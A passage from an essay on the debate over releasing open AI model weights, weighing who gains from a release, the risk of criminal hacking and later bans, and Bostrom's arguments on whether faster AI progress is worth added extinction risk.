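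EleutherAI thought it was futile to keep the technology from dangerous people, whereas Greenblatt expected many deaths from doing the opposite. Commey's model helps explain the difference. Suppose a group without access to a model finds an equally good substitute at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that it still has no substitute after t years is

e^(−λt).

This is also the chance that an immediate release would make a difference to the group at that point. Commey assumes rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, such as independent software maintainers. After a year, a release would make a difference to 39 per cent of sophisticated attackers and 50 per cent of defenders. Amateurs have hardly any other way to get a comparable model, so a release would make a difference to nearly all of them.

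EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of bad actors to cause over 99 per cent of the damage, and thought those people would probably find a model anyway. Greenblatt was worried about amateurs. This is a factual disagreement about who is likely to cause most of the harm, and Commey's model can't settle it because its rates are assumptions. When Commey tried thousands of combinations of assumptions, each of the four release policies came out best in some of them, and how often each did so depended strongly on the ranges allowed.

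Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, said in August 2026 that he was neutral. He doubted that open weights would last, because he expected criminals to use them for hacking until governments panicked and banned them. He thought governments rarely act before a disaster but react strongly afterwards, so AI safety advocates would waste their influence by fighting for a ban now. He also valued open weights as the only way for people to truly own the AI they depend on, a reason unrelated to the pace of progress.

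The hacking may happen soon. Epoch AI reported in late October that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A ban after the first disaster wouldn't remove models that people had already downloaded, but for Alexander's argument to hold, the ban only has to come before much more dangerous models.

Alexander didn't estimate how open weights affect the speed of AI progress, though his argument depends on that speed. He expects AI to make small biological attacks slightly worse before it makes enormous ones possible, which would warn governments. He admits that the warning might never come because such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, an objection that faster progress would strengthen.

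### Would faster be better?

Leahy's company and Greenblatt both counted faster AI as a harm, as Jenner did in the 2024 LessWrong exchange, but many supporters of open weights count it as a benefit.

In 2017 Bostrom asked separately whether faster AI is desirable. He thought it probably was in the near future, mainly because AI would benefit so much of the economy. For example, he said self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of the 1.2 million road deaths each year.

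He thought the answer for AI far more capable than people depended on whose lives count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If such an AI could prevent most deaths, someone who cares mainly about people alive today would have a strong reason to want it sooner. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would care much less about the exact date and much more about whether humanity survives.

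If 1 per cent of the population dies each year, about 0.06 per cent, or roughly 5 million people, die in 22 days. If AI arrived 22 days sooner and immediately ended all deaths, it would save at most that many. If hurrying also raised the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.06 percentage points, the expected deaths among people alive today would cancel the gain. Someone who also counts future generations would refuse the trade at a far smaller risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

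Facts still matter to this choice, because the two kinds of people would agree if hurrying added no risk. Bostrom thought hurrying probably would add risk, because it would leave less time to learn how to control AI. He also expected safety research to gain less from openness than other AI research, because safety researchers would share most of their work anyway. EleutherAI and Greenblatt expected safety research to gain more. They differed partly because Bostrom was writing about sharing ideas and code, whereas EleutherAI and Greenblatt were writing about weights, which safety researchers outside the leading companies can't produce.

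Bostrom gave one reason why even someone concerned only with humanity's survival might want AI sooner. Nuclear war or an engineered disease could destroy civilisation while people wait, and a very capable AI might reduce those dangers. This is a reason to hurry only if each year of waiting adds more risk from other causes than it removes from AI.
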